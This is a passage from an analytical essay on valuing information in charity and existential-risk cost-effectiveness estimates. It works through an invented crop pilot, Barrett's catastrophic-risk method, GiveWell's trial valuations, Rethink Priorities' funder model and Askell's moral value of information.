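The pilot wouldn't change the funder's decision at 1%, where even a positive result leaves the programme looking worse than the safe use, or at 50%, where even a negative result leaves it looking slightly better. It is most useful when the funder is close to undecided beforehand. At 20%, all of its value comes from negative results, which stop the funder from spending $20 million on a programme that probably does little.

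The funder must then compare the EVSI with the cost of the pilot. At the safe use's cost per microprobability, an EVSI of 1.01 microprobabilities is worth about $5 million. If the pilot has to be paid for out of the same $20 million, and the benefits of both options fall in proportion to the money left, the pilot is worth running if it costs less than about $4 million.

The amount of movable money (spending that a finding could redirect) matters as much as the accuracy of the study. If only $5 million of the $20 million is still uncommitted, the pilot's value falls by three quarters. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* illustrates the same point with coffee. Someone who will buy coffee near the office every day for a year might sensibly test all five local shops first, but a visitor in town for a weekend would buy too few cups to justify the testing.

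Computing time used to be an obstacle to calculating the value of information in large models. The simplest method simulates thousands of possible datasets and runs the whole model thousands of times for each one. Heath and colleagues tested four faster methods on three published health models. These took minutes or hours instead of weeks and gave similar answers. For a small existential-risk group, whose model is often five numbers multiplied together, computing time hardly matters. The difficulty is deciding how reliable an experiment would be and who would act on it.

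### Barrett's method for global catastrophic risk

In the pilot example both options cost $20 million, so the funder can compare them by the risk they remove. When options cost different amounts, health economists usually put a price on health and subtract the cost of treatment from the value of the health gained. Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wanted to avoid doing this for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which include existential risks as well as disasters that would greatly harm civilisation without ending it. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) notes that published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, and doubts that the usual price of a statistical life applies on that scale.

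He assumes instead that the decision maker picks whichever option removes the most risk per dollar. An event either counts as a global catastrophe or doesn't, and all catastrophes count as equally bad. The size of the loss then cancels out when he compares options. His value of research is the amount a funder could add to the cost of the option chosen after research before its cost-effectiveness fell to that of the option chosen before:

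Value = E[*c*₁ × *R*₂ / *R*₁ − *c*₂]

Here *c*₁ and *R*₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the option that looked best before the research, and *c*₂ and *R*₂ are those of the best option after it. The first part is what the new risk reduction would have cost at the earlier option's cost per unit of risk reduction, and the second is its actual cost.

The formula works well for the crop programme. Both options cost $20 million, the safe use removes 4 microprobabilities, and perfect information raises the average to 5.6. The formula gives $20 million × 5.6 / 4 − $20 million, or $8 million. Valuing the EVPI of 1.6 microprobabilities at the safe use's price of $5 million per microprobability gives the same result.

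Barrett illustrates the method with two ways of reducing risk. One is a system to track asteroids and extinct comets and deflect them, which would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. It would work only on objects bright enough to see well in advance. The other is a stockpile of a year's food for all 7 billion people then alive, which would cost about $0.70 per person per day, or $1.8 trillion in total. The stockpile would also help after the impact of an undetected dark comet or after a nuclear war.

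He gives every risk a wide range. The annual chance of a catastrophic nuclear war, for instance, lies anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely value. Each measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risks it applies to. Averaging his distributions gives these results, in microprobabilities of global catastrophe per year:

| Option | Cost | Risk removed, impacts only | Cost per microprobability | Risk removed, with nuclear war | Cost per microprobability |
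|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and redirection | $7.5 billion | 0.29 | $26 billion | 0.29 | $26 billion |
| Food stockpile | $1.8 trillion | 4.2 | $430 billion | 190 | $9.6 billion |

The recommendation depends on whether the analysis includes nuclear war. If it covers only impacts, tracking is more cost-effective than the food stockpile in 99.9% of simulated runs, and Barrett puts the value of perfect information at $400 million. If it also includes nuclear war, the stockpile is more cost-effective in 80% of runs, and the value rises to $2 billion.

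### Where the $400 million comes from

A value of $400 million seems odd for research that would change the choice only once in a thousand times. Barrett does not break this value down, so the figures in this check come from recalculating it with his published distributions.

When the best option stays the same within a run, *c*₁ equals *c*₂ and *R*₁ equals *R*₂, so the formula gives zero. This happens in about 9,990 of his 10,000 runs. The whole $400 million comes from the ten or so runs that switch to the stockpile, which average about $400 billion each. Applying the formula run by run gives a switch in 0.1% of cases and a value of about $380 million, so his software almost certainly calculated the figure this way. Because the figure depends on so few runs, another set of 10,000 draws could easily give $250 million or $550 million.

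In each of those runs, the tracking system is nearly useless, so the funder spends $1.8 trillion on food instead of $7.5 billion on tracking. Barrett says he ignores budget limits, but the entire result depends on that assumption. A funder who has less than $1.8 trillion and can't buy part of a stockpile would never switch to food, so the research would have no value. If a partial stockpile is possible and works in proportion to its size, $7.5 billion buys 1/240 of the full stockpile. The value of the research then also falls to 1/240 of the original figure, or less than $2 million.

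Even a funder with $1.8 trillion should probably not switch from tracking to the stockpile. When nuclear war is out of scope, the stockpile removes at most about 25 microprobabilities a year under Barrett's assumptions, at a cost of at least about $72 billion each, nearly three times the average for tracking. The stockpile is the better option in those runs only because tracking is even less cost-effective. If the funder can reduce risk in any other way for $26 billion per microprobability, the sensible response to bad news about tracking is to fund neither.

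For such a funder, research is useful because it shows when the tracking system isn't worth its $7.5 billion. Using Barrett's distributions, that information is worth about $1.7 billion, roughly four times his figure of $400 million. His figure is the value of a switch that hardly anyone could or should make, and it leaves out the more ordinary decision not to build something that doesn't work, so it isn't simply too high.

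His derivation also has a mathematical flaw. It starts by setting the average cost-effectiveness before research equal to the average afterwards, where each average is an expectation of a ratio. He then replaces both with ratios of expectations, arguing that the operations are linear and that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated. But division is not linear, and the cost and effect of the option the funder ends up choosing are correlated, because research sometimes moves the funder from a cheap option with a small effect to an expensive one with a large effect.

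This changes the sign of the answer. After perfect research, the chosen option costs an average of 0.999 × $7.5 billion + 0.001 × $1.8 trillion, or about $9.3 billion, while the average risk removed rises only from 0.29 to about 0.31 microprobabilities. If the calculation uses ratios of expectations, as his derivation does midway, the research is worth about minus $1.5 billion. His final formula uses the expectation of the ratio instead, which makes the result positive again.

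Information can't have a negative value for a funder who is free to ignore it, so the negative value points to a problem with the decision rule. Buying whatever has the best ratio in each case, regardless of scale, doesn't necessarily get the most from the money.

The $2 billion figure is more robust in one respect, because the research changes the choice in a fifth of the runs, for an average gain of about $10 billion each time. But here the funder starts out committed to a $1.8 trillion stockpile and switches to tracking when the stockpile looks weak. The formula counts only the benefit of getting tracking's small reduction at a better price. It leaves out the nearly $1.8 trillion that the funder no longer spends, which could be worth far more.

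Barrett also writes that research can have positive value when the best option is the same before and after, provided the research is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. This contradicts the basic rule. Buying more or less of the same option because of a finding would not be an exception, since that is also a changed decision, and a model would need to list the different amounts as separate options.

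None of this undermines his argument for studying several risks together, because adding nuclear war reverses the recommendation whatever one thinks of the dollar values. He mentions in a footnote that alternative foods of the kind ALLFED studies might be more cost-effective than a stockpile, though more uncertain. Research is often most valuable when an option is cheap and uncertain, because a funder can afford to act on a good result.

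### How GiveWell values a trial

GiveWell can base these calculations on firmer numbers than Barrett could, because later measurements can show whether a health programme worked. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* that GiveWell directs around $10 million a year to new randomised trials, money it could have spent on nets or vaccines. GiveWell (2026) counts 18 grants in 2025, totalling about $39 million, that aimed specifically at improving later funding decisions. These include pilots and searches for new programmes as well as trials.

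GiveWell expresses cost-effectiveness as a multiple of what the same money would achieve as cash given to very poor people. Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, sets out an example of the calculation:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the trial | $2 million |
| Chance of a positive result | 30% |
| Money moved to the programme after a positive result | $10 million a year for 10 years |
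| Cost-effectiveness of the programme after a positive result | 11 times cash |
| Cost-effectiveness of what the money would otherwise fund | 10 times cash |

A positive result moves $100 million, and each dollar moved does as much extra good as one dollar of cash. With a 30% chance of a positive result, the expected benefit is equivalent to $30 million in cash. Discounting later years at 4% reduces this to about $24 million, which is 12 times the cost of the trial. The trial is therefore slightly better than spending the $2 million on programmes at 10 times cash.

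This is EVSI in a simplified form. The trial has no value in the 70% of cases where the money doesn't move, and the gain in the other 30% is the difference in value between the two programmes, not the full value of the better one. The result is sensitive to both inputs. GiveWell would do better to skip the trial if the chance of a positive result were below about 25%, or if the programme turned out to be only 10.5 times as good as cash.

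A trial of eyeglasses shows the method in more detail. According to GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine* (2024), the trial will give glasses to about half of 20,000 working-age adults in India and Kenya who have trouble seeing close up. The rest will get theirs two years later. Two earlier studies suggested that glasses were 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash, but one relied on what people said they earned, and both covered only occupations that need good near vision. The trial's full cost was up to $4.8 million, of which GiveWell's share was $3.8 million.

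In GiveWell's central scenario, there was a 70% chance that it would fund eyeglasses even without the trial, at $34.4 million a year. The model gives a 20% chance that the trial leads GiveWell to add money, a 20% chance that it leads GiveWell to take money away, and a 60% chance that it changes nothing and so adds no value. If money is added or taken away, it goes to a use that is better by one multiple of cash. The central scenario comes to about 15 times cash. GiveWell settled on 13 after averaging over other scenarios and making some rough adjustments.

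One of those adjustments subtracts 20% because the trial's results might be misleading. False positives reduce the value of the invented group's pilot by a similar share, 21%. Finding good programmes would add 1.28 microprobabilities, and false positives would subtract 0.27. GiveWell also subtracts 10% because someone else might have paid for the trial, and adds 20% for the benefit to other funders and researchers.

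However, the spreadsheet seems to understate the value of the trial. Its 20% chance of adding money already counts only cases in which GiveWell would not otherwise have funded eyeglasses, so a positive result should add the full $34.4 million a year. The spreadsheet multiplies this amount by the 30% chance of not funding again, which reduces it to $10.3 million. It similarly reduces the money taken away from $34.4 million to $24 million. Without this double discounting, the central scenario would be worth about 29 times cash.

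The correction also changes where the value comes from. GiveWell attributes 70% of it to moving money away from eyeglasses and 30% to adding money. With the full amounts, each accounts for half in the central scenario. Either way, a large part of the value comes from the possibility of a disappointing result.

The results of the eyeglasses trial are not due until 2027 and 2028, but the trial of New Incentives finished in 2020. New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have children vaccinated. Before the results, GiveWell (2018) gave the programme a 30% chance of being less than 5 times as good as cash, a 65% chance of being 5 to 10 times as good, and a 5% chance of being more than 10 times as good. It expected to move $20 million to $50 million to New Incentives and one other charity if their trials went well, and judged the trials to be 7 to 11 times as cost-effective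 as cash.

The trial covered 167 clinics and cost GiveWell about $4 million. Measles vaccination rose by 14 percentage points and tuberculosis vaccination by 16. The effect on the share of fully vaccinated children was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess. Brown reports that more than $100 million in grants followed.

That $100 million is the money the trial moved, not the value of the trial. If the money would otherwise have gone to programmes at 10 times cash, and New Incentives was worth 11 times, the gain was equivalent to about $100 million in cash, or 25 times the cost of the trial, before discounting. But GiveWell (2025) now thinks its first large grant after the trial, for 2021 to 2023, was about 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, up from its first estimate of 11 times. If that held for all $100 million, the gain would be equivalent to $1.5 billion in cash, or 375 times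 the cost of the trial.

The estimate was higher mainly because the cost per enrolled child fell from an expected $38 to about $18, partly as the programme grew and the Nigerian currency lost value. The trial results had not indicated that this would happen. But GiveWell would not have recommended New Incentives without a trial, so it is fair to give the trial some credit for the unexpected gain as well as the expected one.

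GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a smaller trial, which tested No Lean Season, a programme to help people migrate for seasonal work. Earlier trials had found that the programme raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. The new one found no effect in 2017 and an increase of 12 points in 2018. GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below its threshold, so it did not direct $5 million a year to the programme, as it probably would have otherwise.

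GiveWell can check its forecasts against what happened, and they have often been wrong. Of 21 forecasts about the New Incentives grant, 8 were right. GiveWell still does not know how much vaccination rates would have risen without the programme, because rates were already rising in the trial's control group.

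## How much does a group's estimate change when the value of its experiments is counted, and should it be?

The invented group's direct effect is 0.5 microprobabilities for $1 million, which also pays for the crop pilot. The pilot's result would be worth another 1.01 microprobabilities if a funder with $20 million to spend were certain to act on it, but few small groups can count on such a funder. If there is a 30% chance that the funder acts on the result, the pilot adds about 0.30 microprobabilities. The group's total effect is then about 0.80 microprobabilities, and its cost falls from $2 million to about $1.25 million per microprobability, or $125 million per basis point.

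In symbols, the cost per microprobability is *B* / (*D* + *u* × *V*). *B* is the budget, *D* is the direct effect, *u* is the chance that the funder acts on the result, and *V* is what the result is worth to a funder who does (the EVSI). If both of the funder's options have proportional returns, so that ten times the money removes ten times the risk, *V* also grows in proportion to the movable money. The table gives the group's cost per microprobability:

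| Chance that the funder acts | $5 million movable | $20 million movable | $200 million movable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $1.90 million | $1.66 million | $0.66 million |
| 30% | $1.74 million | $1.25 million | $0.28 million |
| 100% | $1.33 million | $0.66 million | $0.09 million |

The highest cost is 21 times the lowest, although the experiment is the same in every cell. Improving the pilot would make less difference. A pilot whose result was always correct would be worth 1.6 microprobabilities instead of 1.01, but the group could gain as much by raising the chance that the funder acts from 30% to 48%. Agreeing in advance what result would justify the crop programme might be enough to do that.

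The right-hand column depends on a generous assumption about returns. If each option's effect grows with the square root of spending, ten times the money makes the pilot only about 3.2 times as valuable. With $200 million of movable money and a 30% chance of action, the group then costs about $690,000 per microprobability instead of $280,000.

Even $20 million may be too much to assume. In her study for Rethink Priorities, Buhl mentions a grant of about $3 million from Open Philanthropy to a Penn State University team that develops and tests emergency food strategies. If a finding could redirect only $3 million, the pilot adds less than 0.05 microprobabilities and the group's cost falls by only 8%, to $1.83 million. Larger sums would probably have to come from governments. Barrett notes that no single well-funded body has reducing global catastrophic risk as its main aim. Many agencies, foundations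 and companies each control a limited budget and have other goals. He still thinks clear evidence could influence some of them, for instance by helping an agency move money out of a programme that does little. An evaluator would need to estimate separately, for each body, how much money it could redirect and how likely it is to act.

The pilot's value also depends on what else the funder could do with the money. The example assumes a safe use that costs $5 million per microprobability. After a positive result, the crop programme costs about $2 million per microprobability on average, so the pilot wouldn't change the decision of a funder who can already spend the whole $20 million at a lower cost per microprobability. Impact List's figure for AI safety is $1.2 million, which is below the crop programme's. A donor who trusts that figure should give the group no credit for informing a choice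 between AI safety and crops, unless the pilot could be much more accurate.

A donor who can earmark a gift for the invented group's pilot can assess the pilot separately from the rest of the budget. In 2023 ALLFED put the cost of a modest demonstration of one food technology, such as a machine that makes greenhouse covers, at about $200,000. If the pilot costs the same and its only contribution is its result, it removes risk at about $660,000 per microprobability, compared with $1.6 million for the rest of the budget. The donor should use the lower figure only if the group would not have run the pilot without the gift.

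### Rethink Priorities' model of research for funders

Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* applies similar reasoning to reports that recommend better uses of money. It measures benefits in DALYs, years of healthy life, and was written for work on global health and animal welfare. In simplified notation, the expected benefit of a report is:

Benefit = *p* × *M* × (1/*c*₂ − 1/*c*₁) × (2*q* − 1) × *y*

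*M* is the money the report could redirect each year, and *p* is the chance that it does. The funder now pays *c*₁ to avert a DALY and would pay *c*₂ after following the report. *q* is the chance that the recommended use is the better one. *y* is the number of years before the funder would have made the same change anyway. The cost per DALY is the cost of the project divided by the benefit.

One of the published examples uses these inputs:

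| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Money the report could redirect | $1 million a year |
| Chance of finding the funder | 95% (implied by the results) |
| Chance that the report recommends a change | 90% |
| Chance that the funder follows the recommendation | 30% |
| Cost per DALY averted now | $1,000 |
| Cost per DALY averted after the change | $100 |
| Chance that the change is for the better | 99% |
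| Years of credit | 1 |
| Cost of the project | $115,000 |

Multiplying the first three probabilities gives about 26%, so the report redirects $256,500 in expectation. That money averts about 257 DALYs in its present use and 2,565 in the recommended one, a difference of about 2,309. A 1% chance of redirecting money the wrong way reduces this gain by 2%, because the model counts an error as both a missed gain and an equal loss. The remaining 2,262 DALYs cost about $50 each to avert.

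The research is therefore about twice as cost-effective as a donation to the programme it recommends, because each dollar spent on it redirects more than two dollars of the funder's money. If the chance that the funder follows the recommendation fell from 30% to below about 15%, the researchers would do more good by giving their budget to the programme.

Rethink Priorities compares this example and another with GiveWell's recommended charities, which it says avert a DALY for $50 to $100. In the other example, a funder moves from spending $20,000 per DALY averted to spending $250, and the research costs $89 per DALY averted. The $89 is based on a project cost of $88,000, but the listed staffing, which is the same as in the first example, comes to $115,000. Using that cost raises the figure to about $115 per DALY, just above the range for GiveWell's charities.

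The term in brackets shows why it can be better to work with an ineffective funder than with a very good one. Moving a dollar from a programme that costs $20 per DALY to one that costs $10 gains 0.05 DALYs, while moving it from $6 to $5 gains only 0.033. In existential risk, helping a government to spend moderately well may achieve more than refining the choices of a careful foundation, provided the government follows the advice.

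The formula also reproduces the invented group's result. The pilot has a 17% chance of a positive result, and the funder then has a 30% chance of acting on it by moving $20 million from a use that costs $5 million per microprobability to one that costs about $2.01 million. The expected gain is 0.30 microprobabilities. The $2.01 million is an average that already allows for false positives, so the evaluator has to leave out the formula's factor for getting the direction wrong.

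Including that factor would wrongly make the pilot appear harmful, because more than half of its positive results are false and 2*q* − 1 is therefore slightly negative. The funder gains 16 microprobabilities by switching to a good programme and loses only 3 by switching to a bad one. Rethink Priorities' Monte Carlo version avoids the problem by drawing the effectiveness of both programmes at random, so a wrong choice loses only the difference between them.

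Rethink Priorities lists many limits of its model. The model ignores a funder's switching costs, such as exit grants, new staff and new contracts, which would probably be substantial for a crop programme that nobody runs yet. It treats the chance of finding a better use of the money as independent of how good the present use is, although a funder who already chooses well should find improvements harder to come by. It also assumes that funders do not react to one another, are neutral about risk, and spend the money now instead of investing it. Finally, it does not account for the possibility that research may run out of easy decisions to improve.

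Two inputs are especially hard to estimate. One is the chance that the funder will listen, which the examples put at 30% in global health and 95 to 99% for one project in animal welfare. The other is how many years of benefit to credit to the research. Rethink Priorities suspects that a typical funder would have made most changes anyway within a year or two, but that a few might have taken 10 or 20 years. Doubling the number of years doubles the benefit, and even the funder may not know the right number.

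The model works best for research that compares the cost-effectiveness of whole programmes. For a study that answers only part of that question, such as how neglected fungal diseases are, Rethink Priorities suggests assuming a lower chance that the study changes a decision. Most experiments by existential-risk groups are partial in this way. Evaluators of these groups also have to take *c*₁ and *c*₂ from causal-chain models, whereas health researchers can check them against trials.

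### Counting the same benefit twice

The sum of 0.5 and 0.30 is right only if the 0.5 excludes what the pilot achieves by changing the funder's mind. The group's chain contains a 5% chance that someone uses its work. Suppose the evaluator got this by adding a 3% chance that a ministry follows the group's written plans to a 2% chance that the pilot persuades a funder to scale up the crop. Two fifths of the direct effect, or 0.2 microprobabilities, then come from the pilot's result, and the evaluator has to subtract them before adding the value of information. The total is then about 0.60 microprobabilities, at a cost of $1.66 million each instead of $1.25 million.

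Existing models of food pilots make it easy to count the value of information twice. Buhl's model includes a 15 to 60% chance that the pilots lead governments or philanthropists to have strong food plans, so persuasion is already one of its steps. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimates that a pilot of one resilient food would prevent about 16 million deaths in a severe loss of sunlight, by making governments more likely to use the food and by teaching producers how to make more of it. CEARCH lists the pilot's influence on governments as one of its two largest uncertainties. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (2017) similarly models research and development as ways to prepare for a famine. Before adding a separate value of information to any of these estimates, an evaluator would have to find out how much of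 it the estimate already includes.

A useful test is to hold all later spending fixed. The evaluator imagines that every funder and government spends its money exactly as it would have without the group's findings. Risk reduction that would still happen is direct, and the rest belongs to the value of information:

| Route to lower risk | If later spending stays the same | Count it as |
|---|---|---|
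| A ministry follows the group's emergency plan during a famine | Still happens | Direct effect |
| Survivors of a collapse find the group's growing instructions | Still happens | Direct effect |
| A funder moves $20 million to the crop after a positive pilot | Does not happen | Value of information |
| A government cancels a food programme after a negative pilot | Does not happen | Value of information |

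Buhl lists helping the survivors as one way that pilots might be useful, but she gives it little weight because people already know a lot about growing food in harsh conditions.

Causal chains also tend to omit what redirected money would have done otherwise. After a positive pilot, the crop programme removes an average of 9.9 microprobabilities, but the funder gives up the 4 that the safe use would have removed. An evaluator who credited the group with all 9.9 would value the pilot at 0.51 microprobabilities instead of 0.30. Buhl's model includes the cost of the pilots but not what governments would then spend on food plans. This omission matters a good deal if that money would otherwise have gone to preventing nuclear war, but little if it would have gone to roads.

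Two organisations can also claim the same benefit, as a research group and a ministry might if both worked on an emergency plan. If the invented group takes credit for the 5.9 microprobabilities that the funder gains by switching, and the team growing the crop takes credit for all 9.9, a donor can't add the two figures.

### When information is all a group produces

Most research groups affect the world only through the information they provide. An emergency food plan, for example, saves lives only if it changes an official's decision. The line between direct effect and value of information is therefore an accounting convention, and evaluators could reasonably draw it elsewhere, as long as they count each decision the group might change only once.

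Whether to count the value of information matters most for groups that advise funders. Barrett's method for comparing asteroid defence with food stockpiles, for example, reduces risk only if it changes how somebody spends money. An evaluator who does not count the value of information would have to conclude that such work is worthless, even if it redirected billions in spending.

CEARCH's two reports on food disasters show how this kind of research could be valuable. The intermediate report estimated that a food pilot averts 10,000 DALYs per $100,000. It set aside campaigns for government planning, which it considered possibly very cost-effective but hard to assess. CEARCH later estimated that such a campaign averts 24,000 DALYs per $100,000. If both figures are right, a donor who moved $1 million from pilots to campaigns would avert 140,000 more DALYs. The figures come from different models,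 so the real difference could be much larger or smaller. The later report also produces no gain unless it leads a donor to change plans.

In its comment on *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, ALLFED also suggested that CEARCH was treating research as if it consisted only of pilots and field tests. This matters for the value of information because cheaper research is sometimes enough to make the same decision. If a computer model or a literature review shows that a crop would fail, a funder can drop it without paying for a growth chamber.

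No published estimate of an existential-risk group appears to give its cost-effectiveness both with and without the value of information. Buhl gives only one figure, $260 million per basis point. In her model, the pilots reduce risk only through the plans that governments or philanthropists adopt because of them. If an evaluator counts those plans as decisions that the findings change, the direct effect is zero, and the cost per basis point without the value of information is infinite. The 2022 paper on ALLFED's work doesn't model a decision that information could change, and Barrett values research on risks in general rather than the output of a particular group.

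### Why an untested option can be worth trying

In her 2017 talk *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that evaluators should count the value of information explicitly, not as an afterthought. Her argument depends on how firmly people hold a probability. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should put the chance of heads at 50%, and so should someone who has flipped it a million times and seen heads about half the time. But five heads in a row would change the first person's estimate a good deal and the second person's hardly at all. Askell calls an estimate that new evidence would easily change "low resilience".

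She illustrates the consequence with three drugs that cost $100 each. Doctors know that two of them extend patients' lives by five years on average. The third has been through only one trial, and is equally likely to add two years or ten, for an average of six. A doctor who maximises expected value prescribes the third drug. A further trial, costing $5,000, would settle its effect. If it adds ten years, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If it adds two, the doctor switches to one of the other drugs and each later patient gains three years. The trial is therefore worth an expected 1.5 years per later patient.

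The published version of the talk puts the break-even point at 2,000 patients, but its figures imply about 200, which strengthens the talk's argument. The $5,000 spent on the trial would otherwise buy the third drug for 50 people and add 300 years of life, the same number the trial adds for 200 patients.

Another trial of the older drugs would be worth almost nothing, because no plausible result would change what doctors expect of them. In *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2019) concludes that when two options have the same expected value, people should prefer to invest in the one with less evidence behind it. Donors usually have the opposite instinct, and the conclusion seems to contradict Karnofsky's advice to distrust weakly supported estimates.

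Karnofsky's and Askell's positions are compatible if the donor applies Karnofsky's first. Askell's six years is already a sceptical doctor's estimate, marked down from a striking first result. A donor can likewise pull each group's estimate toward the prior, then prefer the less tested of two groups that still look equally good. Askell's argument gives no reason to skip the adjustment toward the prior.

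The value of testing an option depends on whether the funder would have chosen it anyway. *A General Treatment of the Moral Value of Information* points out that when the doctor would already prescribe the untested drug, the size of its best outcome doesn't affect the value of a trial. Patients would gain the same 10 or 20 years from a successful drug without the trial, so the trial is valuable only because it might show that the drug is bad. The funder would otherwise pass over the invented crop programme, so testing it is valuable only because it might turn out to be good.

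Investigating an uncertain option is also worth more when that option could absorb a lot of money. Suppose a funder splits $20 million equally between a safe option and an uncertain one, each of which removes 1 microprobability per $5 million on average, for a total of 4. An investigation is equally likely to show that the uncertain option does nothing or that it works twice as well as expected. The funder would then put everything into the better option, removing 4 microprobabilities in the first case and 8 in the second. The average is 6, so the investigation is worth 2 microprobabilities. If the uncertain option could absorb only $10 million, the second case would remove 6 and the investigation would be worth half as much.

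If a funder gives in proportion to an option's estimated effect per dollar, the total effect grows with the square of that estimate. The value of investigating the option is therefore proportional to the variance of the change the funder expects in the estimate. A donor who ranks options only by their current average estimates will overlook this value. It also helps explain why GiveWell can spend about $10 million a year on trials, since Brown and colleagues report that some of them affected tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

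Askell gives three reasons why information should be especially valuable to people trying to do good: they are very uncertain about which causes are best, they can use what they learn for a long time, and a young field still has things that are easy to discover. The first reason applies well to existential risk, but the second applies only if the catastrophe doesn't come soon. She accepts that someone who fears an imminent disaster may have good reason to act directly rather than gather information.

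### When the claim is empty

Almost any group can claim that its work will teach people something, so a group whose direct effect looks poor may be tempted to appeal to the value of information. The calculation partly guards against this, because a finding that changes no decision adds nothing to the estimate.

*Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* works through a case where the value of information is very close to zero. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor people. Its cost-effectiveness is almost certainly lower than the expected cost-effectiveness of the best alternatives, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, so learning the exact figure would hardly ever change where a donor gives. The information would be worth buying only if the decision involved 7 trillion times as much money as the information cost. Even if the information cost only $100, the decision would have to involve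 $700 trillion, several times SoGive's estimate of all the money in the world.

A group can therefore make its claim checkable by stating who would act on its experiment, how much money they control and what result would change their decision. The least reliable part of the estimate is the chance that they would act. GiveWell can judge this better because it funds trials to inform its own grants and has a fair idea of how it would use the results. A small group that chooses its own experiments has to guess how someone else will respond, and it has an incentive to overestimate the chance of action.

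Groups can also run an experiment and learn little from it. Nikola, tlevin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Getting Actual Value from “Info Value”* that trying something for the sake of information is informative only if the organisers try to do it well and then analyse and share what they learned. They were writing for effective altruism student groups, whose organisers often put little effort into a new programme, reasoning that they will at least find out whether it works.

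*Getting Actual Value from “Info Value”* describes a reading group at Harvard on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. The organisers had previously assigned people to small groups with a fixed leader, time and place. About 60% of those who signed up came to the first meeting and about 15% finished. In 2022 the organisers replaced the small groups with two large weekly meetings, with pizza, and let people come to whichever they liked. About 50 people signed up, but only around 20% came in the first week and around 10% finished.

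The organisers concluded that people don't turn up unless someone expects them and will notice their absence. That is plausible, but many participants also couldn't make either day, so the experiment can't separate the loss of accountability from bad timing. The fall in completion from 15% to 10% is a difference of two or three people out of 50, which could easily be chance. The fall in first-week attendance is much too large to dismiss as chance, and is good enough evidence for another student group to avoid the format. Other groups can learn from this only because the organisers published a failure, which they say is much rarer than publishing a success.

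A badly run pilot can lose most of its value even if everyone reads the result. Suppose the invented group runs its pilot so poorly that it recognises only 30% of good crop programmes instead of 80%, and still gives false positives for 10% of bad ones. The pilot's value to the funder falls from 1.01 microprobabilities to 0.21. Nikola and colleagues similarly argue that a poorly run project is encouraging if it succeeds, but if it fails, people are left unsure whether a well-run version would have worked.

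The harm done by hiding a failure depends on what the funder would do without the result. If the funder initially gives the crop programme a 10% chance of being good, a negative result would not change the funder's choice, so hiding it does the funder no harm. At 20%, only a negative result would change the choice, so if the group publishes only its successes, the pilot has no value to a funder who doesn't know it took place. GiveWell compares a disappointing trial to a first long holiday that ends a relationship, which can save a couple from much greater losses later. A small group whose next grant depends on the crop may find it harder than a funder does to see a failure that way.

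The most serious objection is that these experiments test intermediate steps, and nobody can run one on existential risk itself. Askell imagines a donor who gives $100 to an existential-risk charity mainly to find out how much good it can do, but that donor would never see the risk change. An estimate can be very poorly supported and still be unlikely to change, because nobody can collect the evidence that would change it. Askell's argument applies to weakly held estimates that someone can test, but testing can't resolve much of the uncertainty about existential-risk groups.

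An experiment can still be valuable if it tests a step that would decide where the money goes. Growth chambers can show that a crop dies in the cold, which rules out the programme whatever anyone believes about the collapse of civilisation. A positive result is harder to use because the funder must still guess how much risk a good programme removes, and growth chambers can't test that guess. If the figure is 10 microprobabilities instead of 20, the pilot's value falls by about four fifths, to 0.21, because the programme's advantage over the safe use shrinks much faster than its effect. At 4 microprobabilities or less, the pilot is worth nothing.

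These objections justify strict conditions on counting the value of information, but leaving it out altogether would ignore the difference between a group whose findings redirect millions of dollars and one whose reports nobody reads. An evaluator can give it a separate line in the estimate, along with the likely funder, the amount they might redirect and the result that would lead them to do so. Other groups in the comparison need the same line, or the group that did the extra calculation will look better just because it did it. If the invented group can't name anyone who might act on its pilot, the value of information should be close to zero, and the group's cost should stay at about $2 million per microprobability.
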